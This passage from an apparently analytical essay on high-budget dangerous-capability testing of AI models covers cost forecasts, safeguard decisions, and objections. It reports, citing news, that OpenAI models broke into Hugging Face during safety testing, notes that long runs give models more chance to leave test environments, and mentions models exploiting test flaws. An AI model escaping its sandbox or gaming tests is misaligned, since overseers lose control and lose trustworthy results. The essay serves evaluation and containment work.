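The premium is 25, because 50 million tokens cost 25 times as much as 2 million. By the lag formula from earlier, it would disappear in 1.4 years if costs fell tenfold a year, or in 2 years if they fell fivefold a year. For a study in October 2026, that means about March 2028 or October 2028. The ARC-AGI-1 results suggest also allowing for a much faster fall of 390-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to between six and seven months.

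The evaluators might therefore record a 20% chance that some model reaches 30% by April 2027 for what a 2-million-token run costs today, a 50% chance by March 2028, and an 80% chance by October 2028. They could score these forecasts by average squared error, where lower is better. If a model reached 30% at that cost in January 2028, the three forecasts would score 0.11, while someone who had given 50% to every date would score 0.25.

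These dates hardly matter for the decision about safeguards, because anyone with access to the model can already afford a successful run. If a run costs $10 and works 30% of the time, a success costs about $33 on average. The wait of 1.4 to 2 years applies to people who need results in bulk. For example, 10,000 runs would cost a company $100,000 now and about $4,000 once the premium has gone.

The same premium would give developers time to prepare if the amounts were larger. If the long run cost $1 million and no plausible adversary could spend more than $40,000, they would have perhaps 1.4 to 2 years, or about half a year in a fast case. The decision therefore depends on how the run's cost compares with what an adversary can pay, which can't be determined from the ratio of the two budgets.

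| Where the model crosses the line | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| At ordinary cost | Stronger safeguards before release |
| Only at a higher cost that a plausible adversary could pay | Stronger safeguards before release |
| Only at a cost beyond any plausible adversary | Safeguards ready by the earliest forecast date, and new tests for each new model |
| At no budget tested | No change yet, with the largest budget stated and new tests for each new model |

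### Objections and replies

Critics of high-budget testing can point out that evaluators are already struggling. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that sharply rising compute costs were putting pressure on the people who test frontier models, and that some testers had far less time with a model before its release.

Cost is the easier of these problems to manage. A full study of hacking tasks costs a few thousand dollars at $10 a run, which is very little for an AI company, but a few million at $10,000 a run. An evaluator could start with a few tasks and pay for more runs at the higher price only if the curve was still rising.

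Time is a harder problem, because adding chips doesn't shorten a long serial run much. Evaluators could start testing an earlier version of the model while training continues, and finish the longest runs after release. Finishing after release protects people only if the developer has agreed in advance to restrict access when the results are bad.

Long runs can also be dangerous in themselves. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A larger budget gives a model more opportunity to leave the test environment, so evaluators should secure the environment before they raise the budget. eWeek reported that OpenAI was tightening its controls on network access and permissions, and that containing increasingly autonomous models may take substantial computing resources. A realistic cost estimate for high-budget testing has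 to include containment.

High-budget runs can also produce false alarms. An amplified model may succeed only because the evaluator told it which answers were right, or because it exploited a flaw in the test. Or the result may be real but stay too expensive to matter for longer than expected. Careful checking catches many of the invalid successes, but some false alarms will remain.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad it is to prepare unnecessarily compared with being unprepared. If preparing means a loss of C, and being unprepared when the capability arrives means a loss of L, preparing is worthwhile when the chance that the capability arrives in time to matter is above C/L. If L is 20 times C, any chance above 5% is enough. The least burdensome preparations, such as designing a safeguard without yet imposing it on users, are justified at even lower odds. Registering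 forecasts also helps, because evaluators can check over the years how often the alarms were false.

The opposite mistake is more serious. A developer may run a model for months, see no dangerous success and conclude that its next model will be safe too. Evaluators can discourage this conclusion by stating the budget, the tools and the number of runs, and they can make the test more thorough by using a range of scaffolds. Even a very thorough test that finds no dangerous success is still weak evidence about later models. It can support a decision about the tested model, but each new model needs its own tests.

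Developers can use high-budget results to decide what to build. A published curve shows where extra inference improves performance, and a record of a successful run can serve as training data for a cheaper model. A company can learn this about its own models without help, so publishing the results adds risk mainly by informing its rivals. Evaluators can limit the risk by publishing the score, the budget and the general kind of task, while keeping the tasks, the scaffold and the records of the runs private. AISI already does part of this by testing on private exercises and reporting results for the whole suite. Withholding the details makes the work harder for outsiders to check, so evaluators could share them with a few independent reviewers who agree not to use them for training.
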